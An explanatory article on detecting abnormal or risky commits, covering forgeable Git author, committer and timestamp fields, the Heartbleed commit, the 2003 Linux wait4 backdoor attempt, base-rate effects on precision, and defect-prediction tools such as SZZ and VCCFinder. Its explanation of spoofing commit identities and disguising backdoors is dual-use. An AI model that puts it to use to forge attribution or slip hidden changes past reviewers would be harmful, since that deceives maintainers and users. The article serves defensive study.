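# Abnormal commit detection and its use for flagging risky code changes by AI agents

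## What a commit records and how a detector is scored

Abnormal commit detection automatically searches a software project's history for changes that deserve a second look. Programmers keep their code in a repository, which preserves every past version, and each recorded change is a commit. A detector gives every commit a score, and a person reads the ones that score highest. Researchers have built such tools since about 2008. Some alert developers to unusual activity, others predict bugs, and a smaller group looks for code that an attacker has planted. Lately the question of which changes deserve a second look has also come up for coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human input.

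A famous commit to the encryption library OpenSSL shows what information a detector can use. Stephen Henson, a core developer, added a feature in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (2011), which lists him as both author and committer, with the same time for both, 22:59:57 UTC on 31 December. The author field is for whoever wrote the change, and the committer field is for whoever entered it. The message gives a ticket number, credits the submission to Robin Seggelmann, lists "steve" as the reviewer and describes the feature in four words. Two long identifiers point to the tree, a snapshot of all the project's files after the change, and to the parent, the commit directly before it. The diff shows the lines that the change adds and removes. In the file `ssl/d1_lib.c`, it adds eight lines and removes none.

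Seggelmann wrote this code, but he appears in neither identity field. A program that relies on the author field would credit his work to Henson and compare it with Henson's habits. The commit also doesn't show when Seggelmann sent his patch. Linux Today's *Heartbleed coder admits oversight but backs open source* says he submitted it at one minute to midnight on the last day of the year, but that is the time of Henson's commit, converted to German time. Author time and committer time can also differ. In Langley's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (2014), a later repair to the same feature, the author time is exactly 12:00:00 and the committer time is 13:17:39. The round author time suggests that someone set it by hand or by script.

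### Which fields a submitter can set

Git, which most projects use to keep their history, does not verify users' identities. A hosting platform such as GitHub adds its own records, some of which are tied to a login.

| Item | Where it comes from | Can the submitter falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer | The submitter's settings | Yes |
| Both timestamps | The submitter's clock or settings | Yes |
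| Message, including any "reviewed by" line | Text from the submitter | Yes |
| Changed files and diff | Git's comparison of two snapshots | No, though the submitter chooses the content |
| Account shown beside the commit | GitHub's match on the email address | Yes, with someone else's address |
| Account that pushed or merged | GitHub's login record | Only with that account's credentials |
| "Verified" signature | GitHub's check against a cryptographic key | Only with the key |

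According to Git's manual, the names, email addresses and dates in a commit come from six environment variables that any user can set before committing. If they are empty, Git uses configuration that the user also controls. The manual also describes an option that makes the committer the author of an existing commit and renews the author timestamp. These features have honest uses, such as letting a maintainer who commits a contributor's patch set the author variables to the contributor's name.

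The diff is harder to misstate because Git computes it by comparing the commit's tree with its parent's. The commit itself stores only the tree, the parents, the author and committer with their times, and the message. A submitter can split a large change into ten small ones, but cannot make two thousand altered lines show up as two. Git also identifies every object by a checksum of its contents, so editing an old commit changes its identifier and that of every commit built on it.

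GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site picks the account shown beside a commit by matching the email address in the commit, and that the match gives that account no access to the repository. The account is therefore not an authenticated identity, though it looks like one. The login check applies only to the push, the step that sends commits from a developer's machine to the platform, and it covers only the right to push. *Trying to Identify GitHub Spoofing* (Maney, 2023), written for a company that sells a detector, demonstrates that a push still succeeds after two configuration commands change the name and address.

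GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a log that ties pushes, merges and force pushes (pushes that rewrite history) to logged-in users. Before GitHub announced this log in *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023), users had to contact GitHub support to see a repository's pushes. Researchers who only download a copy of a repository do not get the log.

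Developers can close part of the gap by signing commits with a private key. According to *About commit signature verification*, GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature is valid and "Unverified" if verification fails, and by default it gives unsigned commits no label. A missing label is weak evidence of anything, since one of GitHub's own merge options rewrites commits and leaves them without a verified signature. A "Verified" label also has limits, because under the scheme in *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024), a commit that passes verification keeps the label even if the owner later revokes the key. A commit signed with a stolen key can therefore stay "Verified" after the theft is discovered.

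### Unusual, risky and malicious commits

An anomalous commit differs strongly from the past commits of its repository or author, whatever the reason. A risky commit is likely to introduce a defect or a vulnerability, whether or not anyone intended it. A malicious commit is made to cause harm. A detector built to find one type may be poor at finding the others, so its score on one type is little evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

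Many anomalous commits are harmless. In *Anomalicious*, Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran a detector over a small Java repository. It flagged a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Someone had renamed a package, which produced an unusually large change. The detector also flagged two commits that had removed malware from the same repository.

Henson's commit was risky because it introduced the vulnerability later known as Heartbleed. A heartbeat is a short message that one computer sends to another and expects back, and it includes a two-byte number giving the length of its content. In the version that Henson committed to another branch (a parallel line of the project's history), the code reads that number, reserves a reply of matching size and copies that many bytes into it, without checking that the sender supplied that many. A sender who overstates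 the length gets back whatever was next in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes according to Langley. According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), Seggelmann said he had missed validating the length, and the reviewer missed it as well.

The metadata would have given little sign of this, since the commit had a named contributor, a ticket and a reviewer from the core team. Its size might have triggered a flag, because the change adds about 150 lines to a single file on that other branch, but that flag would have pointed to the feature rather than the missing check. An off-by-one error in a file that its author edits every week is a clearer example of a risky change that isn't abnormal.

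A malicious commit can be as small as two lines. In November 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's code and added two lines to a function called `wait4`. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines look like routine error checking but contain `current->uid = 0` where a programmer would normally write `==`. User number zero is root, which has full control of the machine, so the single equals sign gives the current user that control instead of checking whether they already have it. Any program could have taken over the machine by calling `wait4` with a particular invalid combination of options.

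The intruder had also falsified the author field. The log entry that McVoy (2003) posted to the kernel's mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* reads "author: davem", which Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) identified as a false attribution to David Miller, a long-time Linux developer. A detector that checked only size and author would have found two lines from a trusted developer. But the server held a mirror of a master copy kept in another system, BitKeeper, and every genuine change in the mirror carried a link back to the master. This change had no link, so it "stood out immediately", in the words of the kernel journalist Jonathan Corbet, quoted in InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013). By McVoy's account, a routine check of the transferred files flagged it. Whether a commit counts as anomalous therefore depends on what the detector compares.

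Risky and malicious commits can contain identical code. Techpartner.news' *Heartbleed coder* recounts that after Heartbleed, the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked whether someone had inserted the bug deliberately. Nobody could have determined that from the fields in a commit. The label "malicious" has to come from outside the commit, through an investigation, a confession or a match with known malware. This is one reason researchers have so few confirmed examples to test on.

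### From baseline to flag

Most anomaly detectors compare a new commit with a baseline, the record of past behaviour. For example, if an author's commits have added 40 lines on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 30, a new commit that adds 130 lines deviates by (130 − 40) / 30 = 3 standard deviations. The detector counts a commit as an outlier if its deviation exceeds a threshold, which Gonzalez and colleagues set at two standard deviations for measurements of this sort. If the overall result is suspicious enough, the tool sends the commit and the reasons for the flag to a maintainer (one of the people who decide what enters the project), who still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

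A threshold of this kind flags commits even in a healthy project, because about 5% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Designers therefore tend to combine several signals before raising a flag. New contributors have no history to deviate from, so a detector must either judge them against the whole project or treat their being new as a warning. Detectors that learn from labelled examples estimate a probability of harm instead of measuring distance from a baseline, but they still rely on a threshold and a human reader.

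### Why most flags are false when bad commits are rare

Scoring a detector involves four proportions. The detection rate, also known as recall or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of bad commits that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless commits that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged commits that are bad, and it is the proportion a maintainer sees when reviewing flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all commits that are bad. "Bad" means whichever target the test used, so a detector's precision for risky commits cannot be used as its precision for malicious commits.

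The first two rates and the base rate fix the precision. Among N commits, N × p are bad, and the detector flags TPR × N × p of them. The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and it flags FPR × N × (1 − p) of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 commit in 10,000 is malicious and that a detector flags 80% of malicious commits and only 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million commits, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless commits. Precision is therefore 80 / 10,079, or about 0.8%, even though the detection and false-alarm rates look good. A maintainer has to read roughly 125 flagged commits to find each malicious one, which takes about 21 hours at ten minutes per flag.

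The detector below never changes, with 80% detection and 1% false positives throughout. Only the base rate does.

| Base rate | Precision | Flags read per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% | 1.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 126 |

A study that tests on equal numbers of malicious and harmless commits falls in the top row, and its precision will not hold in a working repository. Even a test on complete histories can overstate how well a tool works if the researchers picked the repositories because attackers had infected them. Gonzalez and colleagues had 15 known malicious commits among about 2,350, a base rate of about 0.6%, roughly sixty times the rate in the invented example.

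For the malicious commits at the bottom of the table, catching every one would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise precision to 7.4%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. For rare targets, the false-positive rate is therefore the first figure to check, and it should be reported to enough decimal places.

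The detector can still be useful. A maintainer in the example would find 80% of the malicious commits by reading about 1% of all commits, and a flagged commit is about eighty times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. Spending 21 hours of reading per backdoor might be worthwhile for a library that runs on most of the world's servers, but a volunteer with a small package would probably switch the tool off within a week.

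Many papers report none of these rates at a fixed threshold and instead give the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random bad commit above a random harmless one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because it compares one commit from each group regardless of group size, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but the number of harmless commits a maintainer sees before reaching a bad one does. If a detector with an AUC of 0.99 ranks one malicious commit among 9,999 harmless ones, each harmless commit has on average a 1% chance of ranking above the malicious one, so about 100 of them are expected to come before it in the queue.

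The AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. A project that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of its commits can use only the far left edge of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. Two detectors can therefore both have an AUC of 0.95 even if one catches most malicious commits in that range and the other catches none.

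## Unusual commits as a notification problem, 2008 to 2018

Researchers first built tools to find unusual commits because developers could not keep up with their notifications. A GitHub user who "watches" a project receives a notice of each push or bug report in it. *Identifying unusual commits on GitHub* (Goyal, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017) found that active developers typically received dozens of such notices a day and that a single busy project could produce more than 100. One developer interviewed for the paper said that getting useful information out of the feed was "very much a crap shoot". A filter that picked out unusual commits might help, so researchers built detectors and evaluated them by asking developers what they thought of the flagged commits. None of the studies below tested a detector on known bugs or backdoors, though security researchers reused many of the same features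 in 2021.

### How large a typical commit is

Calling a commit unusual requires some idea of a normal one. In *What's a Typical Commit?*, Alali, Kagdi and Maletic (2008) counted the files, lines and hunks (unbroken blocks of changed lines) in each commit from the histories of nine open-source systems. They sorted the commits into classes from extra small to extra large, and about 75% were quite small by all three measures. They did not flag unusual commits, so they do not report what share were unusual.

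They also compared the words in commit messages with the size classes. Terms that suggest a bug fix went with fairly small commits, according to a passage from their paper quoted in yegor256's *Commits Density*. In *What do large commits tell us?*, Hindle, German and Holt (2008) sorted large commits by hand and similarly found that large commits more often improve working code, while small ones more often correct faults. A tool that flags large commits will therefore tend to find reorganisations rather than bug fixes.

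Very large commits are rare, but much more common than they would be if commit sizes followed a bell curve. *The Commit Size Distribution of Open Source Software*, which covers more than 9,000 projects as of March 2008, reports that commit sizes follow a power law, meaning that the share of commits above a given size shrinks only slowly as that size grows.

### Deviation from a developer's own average

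The first tool of this kind did not account for that tail. *UEDashboard* (Leite, Treude and Figueira Filho, 2015) describes a web page that shows a team a feed of unusual events from its history in Subversion, an older alternative to Git. The tool measures the time since the last commit, the time since each file last changed, and how many files and lines each commit adds, deletes and modifies. It also counts added and modified methods (named blocks of code) and tracks how much more complex the code has become.

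Unless a measurement needs a different comparison, the tool flags a commit when its value is more than two standard deviations from the mean of the developer's past commits. Leite and colleagues chose this threshold because it would flag roughly one event in 20 on a bell curve, which seemed about right to them, but they had not checked that their measurements followed one. Two other rules, which they call commit smells, flag files that unusually many developers have changed or that have changed unusually often.

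They tried the tool on a team of about 15 developers at SINFO, a Brazilian organisation that maintains university information systems. The tool flagged 98 (46%) of the team's 215 commits in March 2015. Without the two smells, it still flagged 59 (27%), far more than one in 20.

Much of the excess comes from running so many checks. If eleven independent measurements each flagged 5% of commits, 43% of commits (1 − 0.95^11) would get at least one flag. The real measurements overlap, since a commit that adds many files usually adds many lines too, which lowers the total. But some measurements flagged well over 5% of commits. The tool flagged 21 commits, almost 10%, for the number of lines they deleted.

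Five developers and a manager then each rated four of their own commits, two flagged and two not, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated the flagged commits 3.3 for difficulty on average and the others 2.1, a statistically significant difference. They did not rate the flagged commits as more critical. They did rate them as less typical, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. These 24 commits from one team are thin evidence, but a larger survey later found the same pattern.

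### Why standard deviations fit commit sizes badly

A long tail in commit sizes can make the two-standard-deviation rule miss unusually large commits. Suppose a developer's last ten commits changed 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 35 and 900 lines. The median is 9 lines, but the 900-line commit raises the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to about 267. The rule would then flag only commits of more than 634 lines, so a 600-line commit would pass even though it is more than sixty times the median.

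Without the 900-line commit, the limit falls to 31 lines, so the same rule flags the developer's ordinary 35-line commit. The table compares this rule with one that uses quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the data. The quartile rule flags any commit whose size is more than three interquartile ranges (the distance between the two quartiles) above the upper quartile.

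| Largest commit in the history | Limit at two standard deviations | Limit at three interquartile ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 35 lines (the 900-line commit removed) | 31 lines | 52 lines |
| 900 lines | 634 lines | 65 lines |
| 9,000 lines | 6,303 lines | 65 lines |

One huge commit, such as an imported library, can thus stop a standard-deviation detector from flagging any later change below several thousand lines, but it hardly moves the quartile limit. In this example, both rules have lower limits below zero, so neither can flag a commit for being too small, and neither would have flagged the two-line backdoor attempt on the Linux kernel.

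Real histories can be worse than the example. Goyal and colleagues fitted a curve to the commits of node.js, a widely used JavaScript system, in which the share of commits larger than x lines is (2.56 / x)^0.44. Half the commits on this curve change about 12 lines or fewer, but the curve has no finite mean or standard deviation because its exponent is below 1. The average keeps climbing as the history grows, because sooner or later a new commit outweighs the earlier ones. A program can always compute an average from a finite history, but the result depends mostly on a handful of the largest commits.

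The quartile rule also works poorly on skewed data. *Unusual Events in GitHub Repositories* (Treude, Leite and Aniche, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) applied it to 426,133 commits from 200 randomly chosen GitHub projects. If the number of added lines had followed a normal distribution, the rule would have flagged about one commit. It flagged 40,528, or nearly 10%. For the number of added files it flagged 13%, probably in part because many commits add no files. When at least three-quarters of a project's commits add none, both quartiles are zero, and a single new file makes a commit an extreme outlier.

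### Which events developers wanted to hear about

Treude and colleagues deliberately started with a broad set of measurements and let developers narrow it. They defined 29 basic measurements for commits, issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) and pull requests (proposals to merge one or more commits). For commits, these included the number of lines, files and comments, the length of the message, and the days since the previous commit. They then repeated the measurements in narrower contexts, such as commits by the same person or changes to the same file, which brought the total to 151 event types.

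Because a commit could be unusual in so many ways, the rule flagged 58.81% of commits on at least one count, along with 46.22% of pull requests and 29.81% of issues. Comparisons within a single file produced especially many flags, and an unusual gap since the file's previous change was enough on its own to flag 26% of commits. One commit received 1,316 flags because the tool counts each file, file type and label separately. Treude and colleagues concluded that a tool which flags more than half of everything is "arguably not useful".

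They emailed 1,549 developers who had recently made an unusual commit in one of the projects, and 140 answered. Each developer saw up to 12 items from their own project, half of them flagged, and said whether each was typical and whether it had been difficult. Developers learned why an item was an outlier only after giving these answers, for example that a pull request changed 72 files when most in the project changed between 2 and 13. They then ticked the facts that seemed useful to know.

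They ticked 414 out of 2,096, or about 20%. Among event types with more than five ratings, only six appealed to at least half of the people who rated them.

| Unusual event | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|
| Lines modified in a commit | 60% |
| Comments on a pull request | 57% |
| Days an issue stayed open | 53% |
| Comments on an issue, compared with issues under the same label | 50% |
| Lines deleted in a commit | 50% |
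| Lines added in a commit | 50% |

These percentages are uncertain because the ratings were spread over 142 event types, about 15 each on average, so a gap between 50% and 60% could easily be chance. But five of the six compare an item with the whole project, and the narrower contexts mostly got poor ratings. Some developers found a line count split by file and label too fine-grained. Ten pointed out that a flagged commit changed only documentation or formatting, and four had no interest in statistics on automated commits.

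Keeping only the six types cut the flagged share to 15% of commits, 8% of issues and 4% of pull requests. In a project with the median history of 1,352 commits, that is still about 200 flagged commits.

As at SINFO, unusual items stood out more for their difficulty than for their strangeness. The odds that a developer called an item difficult were 2.57 times as high for flagged items as for the rest, and 11 times as high for pull requests with an extreme number of comments. Overall differences in how typical developers found the items were smaller and mostly inconclusive. Developers apparently regard hard tasks as a normal part of the job, so a commit that is a statistical outlier may not seem odd to a colleague.

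### Scoring a commit against its repository and its author

Goyal and colleagues replaced the single cut-off with a score from 0 to 1 for each commit, where 0.5 is average. Their tool takes ten measurements: several counts of lines and files, the length of the message in words, the hour of the commit, and the types of file changed. For most of these, it keeps separate profiles of the repository and the developer. A change to a Java file may be routine for the project but unusual for a developer who has only edited web pages.

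The tool builds a personal profile for a developer only after more than 20 commits. Until then it uses 0.5 for the personal half of the comparison, so a newcomer counts as average on that half whatever they submit. The tool identifies developers by email address, so a person with two addresses has two histories, and a commit made under someone else's address is added to that person's history.

The score for a commit's size is 1 minus the share of commits that the fitted curve predicts will be larger. The curve can distinguish between commits larger than any before them. In node.js, it gives 0.9957 for a commit of 600,000 lines and 0.9984 for one of six million. Using the percentage of earlier commits that are smaller would be simpler, but every commit larger than the previous largest would then score exactly 1. The curve fits less closely for smaller commits. It gives a 2,770-line commit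 about 0.95, although that commit is larger than 97% of earlier ones.

The tool scores a commit's hour as 1 − p^0.218, where p is the average hourly share of past commits over a three-hour window. The exponent is chosen so that an hour with exactly 1/24 of all commits scores 0.5. In the history of the text editor Atom, only 0.7% of commits fell around 10:00 UTC, so a commit at that time scores 0.67. A commit at the busy hour of 23:00 scores 0.40.

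The tool scores the file types in a commit on several profiles and keeps the highest score for each profile. One profile measures how rare a file type is. Only 0.1% of node.js commits touch a Ruby file, so a commit that does scores 0.999. Another profile scores unusual combinations. JavaScript files appear in 49% of the project's commits and Markdown files in 12%, but both appear together in only 4%, so the pair scores 1 − 0.04/0.12 = 0.67.

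To combine two scores a and b, the tool computes a + b − ab, then combines the result with the next score, and so on. The result is never lower than the highest single score, so nine normal measurements can't pull down one very unusual one, as they would in an average. But the combined score quickly approaches 1. Ten average scores of 0.5, for example, combine to 0.999. Goyal and colleagues therefore first shrink each score x to 1 − (1 − x)^0.067, which turns 0.95 into 0.18 and 0.999 into 0.37. Ten average scores then combine to 0.37, and replacing one of them with 0.999 raises the total to 0.59.

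Shrinking every score by the same exponent changes the spacing between commits but not their ranking. It also leaves a weakness in the formula, which counts each score as independent evidence even though lines added, total lines and files changed all rise together in a big commit, and the repository and developer profiles both include them. Commit size therefore affects the result more than a list of ten measurements suggests.

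A browser plug-in shows the user the result by colouring unusual commits on GitHub's history page. Along with the number, it gives reasons drawn from the five profiles with the highest scores. For example, it might report that the commit changed a type of file involved in fewer than 0.07% of the repository's changes. Researchers later tested this method as a baseline on real backdoors, although it was not designed to detect them.

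### What 173 developers made of the scores

To test the tool, Goyal and colleagues asked GitHub users to pick a project they knew but did not lead. From up to 200 of the project's most recent commits, the tool chose one from the 5% with the highest scores, two from the next 5% and two from the lowest 60%. The share of commits labeled unusual was therefore fixed in advance at 10%. Participants rated how unusual and how important each commit seemed, then rated them again with the tool's explanations shown. The 173 people who finished assessed 503 commits.

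The score correlated only weakly with participants' opinions. The correlation was 0.12 with their ratings of unusualness and 0.16 with their ratings of importance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. It was higher, at 0.29, among the 38 participants who had mentioned size when asked what makes a commit stand out.

Goyal and colleagues describe the tool's recall as high because it had flagged 68% of the commits that participants found unusual. But three of every five commits in the survey were flagged, so random ratings would have produced a figure of about 60%. Precision was low, as participants agreed with only 40% of the selections from the top 5%.

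The explanations had more effect. After reading why a commit was an outlier, participants raised their ratings of commits in the top 5% more often than they lowered them. The correlation between their ratings of unusualness and importance rose from 0.10 to 0.39. Developers who did not care that a commit was unusual could change their minds when they learned that it touched a type of file the project rarely changes.

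Part of this shift may come from the survey itself. Participants first judged whether a commit was "important to me" and later whether they wanted it brought to their attention, which is a slightly different question. In a pilot with 26 people, answers to two similar questions correlated at 0.67, so some change was to be expected even without an explanation of why a commit was unusual. Answers changed more in the full survey, where the correlation was 0.47. However, the survey had no control group that saw irrelevant facts about the commits, and people who have just read five reasons why something is odd may be inclined to agree.

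Participants considered most of the measurements useful but disagreed about the time of day. The survey had used a cruder version of that score, which gave a fixed high value to commits made at times that accounted for fewer than 5% of the total. If those times were single hours, even commits made in an average hour, which accounts for 4.2%, would have received the high value. Goyal and colleagues searched for the combination of profiles that best matched the first round of ratings. The strongest profiles were the number of lines compared with the developer's past commits and the number of files changed. Even the best combination explained only 7% of the variation in what developers called unusual, and 12% after they had read the explanations.

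## Predicting which changes will cause defects, 2013 to 2026

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates how likely each new commit is to cause trouble. Researchers train a model on past commits that did or did not turn out to contain bugs, whereas the studies of unusual commits asked developers for their opinions and never checked whether the flagged changes broke anything. "Just in time" means that the warning comes when a developer submits the change and still remembers the details. Older defect predictors warned about whole files, often long after the changes were made, and a single file could have many editors, as many as 155 in Mozilla.

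Unlike anomaly detection, this work uses labels for a target that researchers choose in advance, which is always a risky commit. With labels, researchers can count hits and misses, and the model can learn which measurements matter. The first two tools below predict bugs of any kind, and the detectors from VCCFinder onwards predict security vulnerabilities.

### How a past commit gets its label

Nobody marks a commit as faulty on the day it goes in, so researchers work backwards from repairs. Their usual method is SZZ, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), applied it in three steps:

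1. Search the commit messages for words such as "fixed" or "bug" and for the number of a bug report. "Fixed bug 12345" would qualify.
2. Look up report 12345 in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the commit really repaired a bug.
3. List the lines that the repair changed, and ask the version-control system which commit last touched each of them. Git's command for this is `git blame`. The commit it names gets the label "defect-inducing".

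Every other commit counts as harmless.

Skipping the second step can make a large difference. Kamei and colleagues found that 5% of the changes in Mozilla were defect-inducing, whereas an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which accepted matching messages without checking them, put the share at 29.9%. The third step is based on the assumption that the last person to change a faulty line introduced the fault, though that person may only have re-indented it. This step also works only if the fix changes or removes an existing line. Programmers usually fix a missing check, such as the missing length check in Heartbleed, by adding lines, which have no earlier version to trace.

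Bugs also take time to surface. Henson committed the code containing the Heartbleed bug at the end of 2011, and Langley fixed it in 2014. Anyone who built a training set in between would have labelled Henson's commit harmless.

Researchers have measured how often such labels are correct for vulnerabilities. Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues (2025) compared 12 techniques for finding the commits that introduced known vulnerabilities in Java projects. The highest detection rate was 0.89, but no single technique had a precision above 0.60, so at least 40% of the commits each one flagged had not introduced the vulnerability. Combining techniques raised precision to at least 0.7. In *V-SZZ*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2022) adapted SZZ to vulnerabilities and reported an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.736 for C and C++ and 0.630 for Java. Researchers use the same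 labels to train and evaluate detectors, so some of a detector's apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels.

### Fourteen measurements of a change

Kamei and colleagues described each change with 14 measurements in five groups.

| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files before the change |
| Spread | Number of subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits fall across the files |
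| History | Number of developers who had changed these files, average time since the files last changed, number of separate commits that made those last changes |
| Author experience | The author's earlier changes, the same count weighted towards recent years, and earlier changes in the same subsystem |
| Purpose | Whether the message describes a bug fix |

They measure evenness with entropy. If p_k is the share of the changed lines that fall in file k, the entropy is

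H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

and dividing it by log₂ n, where n is the number of files, puts it between 0 and 1. A change of 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46, or 0.92 after the division. If 58 of the 60 lines were in one file and the other two files had one line each, the result would be 0.15. For recent experience, they divide this year's changes by 1, last year's by 2 and so on. A developer with three changes this year, four last year and three the year before scores 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

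Anomaly detectors use many of the same measurements, but their designers decide how much each one counts. Kamei and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled changes. They took the logarithm of every measurement except the yes-or-no one for purpose, which keeps a few enormous commits from dominating the fit. They also deleted harmless changes at random from the training data until there were as many harmless changes as defect-causing ones, but left the test data unchanged.

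The data covered more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. Flagging every change with a probability above 0.5 caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes on average, with a precision of 34%.

The open-source projects had an average of 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of which introduced a defect. The model flagged 3.4 a day, 1.3 correctly and 2.1 wrongly. Kamei and colleagues consider that a reasonable burden, and for ordinary bugs it probably is. But wrongly flagging 2.1 of 7.5 harmless changes is a false-positive rate of about 28%, which is acceptable only because one change in five was faulty. If only 1 in 100 changes were faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would mean that about 2% of flagged changes were faulty.

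The test was also somewhat easier than real use. Kamei and colleagues split the changes into ten parts without regard to date, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. The model could therefore learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on, which a working tool can't do.

In most of the open-source projects, changes were riskier if they touched many files, altered a large part of them or repaired an earlier bug. Changes to recently edited files were also riskier, but in two of the commercial projects they were less risky. Developers with more past changes were less likely to introduce a defect in three open-source projects, but more likely to in two others and one commercial project. Kamei and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may get the more complex parts of a system. A count of past commits is therefore an unreliable sign of safety even for human developers.

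### What a team can do with a high score

A change that is likely to contain a defect may also take a long time to review. Kamei and colleagues therefore asked how many faulty changes a team would find if it could review only 20% of all changed lines. Reviewing changes in random order would find 20% of the faulty ones. Reviewing those with the highest predicted probability of a defect first found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, presumably because the riskiest changes tend to be large and soon reach the 20% limit.

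Their second model predicted defects per changed line. Suppose a 1,000-line change has a 60% chance of containing a defect, and ten 20-line changes each have a 20% chance. Reading the large change covers an expected 0.6 defective changes in 1,000 lines, while reading the ten small ones covers an expected 2 in 200 lines. Ranking changes this way found 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, again for 20% of the reading, but it did worse than random order in Mozilla.

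The commercial projects belonged to two companies that inspected every change, so they could use the score to inspect only the riskiest ones. One project was a telephone switching system with thousands of people working on it. Staff there investigated each failed software update and recorded the change responsible, so the labels didn't depend on SZZ. About 2.5% of the changes had caused a failure. Kamei and colleagues call the model's precision on this project very low, but more than 20% better than random flagging. Its precision was therefore about 3% or somewhat more, so a reviewer would read roughly 30 flagged changes to find one that caused a failure. The study scored past changes and did not measure whether reviewers who saw the scores caught more bugs.

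### Commit Guru

*Commit Guru* (Rosen, Grawi and Shihab, 2015) turned the method into a public website. A user enters the address of any public Git repository. The site downloads the repository's history, computes all of Kamei and colleagues' measurements except purpose, and adds new commits daily.

The site identifies repairs only by their commit messages, looking for "bug", "fix", "wrong", "error", "fail", "problem" or "patch". This lets it work on projects without a bug tracker, but it would also count a commit with the message "Add error page" as a repair and mark the commits that last changed the replaced lines as the source of a bug. To reduce such errors, it traces only files whose endings match a list of 144 code and script types, which excludes changes to a manual's wording.

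For commits from the last three months, the site shows a predicted risk instead of a label, since their bugs may not have surfaced yet. Some bugs, such as Heartbleed, take much longer than that to surface. The prediction again comes from logistic regression. The site adds one measurement at a time, starting with lines added, and keeps each one only if it is statistically significant and the earlier ones remain significant. When two measurements overlap, the earlier one therefore tends to stay, which favors the size measurements because they come first.

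The tool colours each commit's measurements so that a developer can see what stands out. Red means a value is above the median for the project's risky commits, and green means it is below the median for its other commits. Rosen and colleagues describe the tool but don't report its accuracy.

### From bugs to vulnerabilities

Vulnerabilities are a narrower target than bugs and much rarer. In *VCCFinder*, Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) studied 170,860 commits in 66 C and C++ projects. They traced 718 entries in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to 640 commits. They blamed the lines each fix deleted and, because security fixes often add a check, the lines just before and after any inserted block. They then labelled the commit blamed for the most lines. When they checked 96 of these labels by hand, only three were wrong. That error rate is far lower than the one Hinrichs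 and colleagues found for Java, though here the researchers were checking their own method.

Commits that introduced vulnerabilities added 306 lines on average, compared with 72 for other commits. Their authors had written 5% of the project's commits on average, compared with 15% for other commits. The keyword `goto`, which makes a program jump to another place in the code, appeared 5.9 times per vulnerability-introducing commit, compared with 0.4 in other commits.

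VCCFinder describes each commit by which features are present in it. The features include words from the commit message, names and keywords from the code, and measurements sorted into ranges, such as "author contribution near zero". A linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, learns a weight for each feature. The commit's score is the sum of the weights of the features present, so reviewers can see which ones raised it.

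Perl and colleagues trained VCCFinder on commits up to the end of 2010 and tested it on commits from 2011 to 2014. When they split the commits at random instead of by date, precision was about 15% higher. For the main comparison, they set VCCFinder to the same detection rate as Flawfinder, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns.

| Tool | Commits flagged | Known vulnerable | Precision |
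|---|---|---|---|
| VCCFinder | 89 | 53 | 60% |
| Flawfinder | 5,513 | 53 | 1% |

Both tools found 24% of the 219 vulnerable commits. VCCFinder raised 36 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Some of those 36 commits may have been vulnerable, since a commit can be vulnerable without having a CVE entry, and a project later confirmed that one of them was.

In *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach for the identification of vulnerability-contributing commits* (2021), Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues tried to replicate these results and failed. The original team sent them a database with 38 usable projects and 723 vulnerable commits, but the published description listed 66 projects and 640 vulnerable commits. The original paper also gave too little detail for them to recreate all the measurements. From its precision curve, they read a detection rate of only about 5% at 80% precision, and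 almost no precision at an 80% detection rate.

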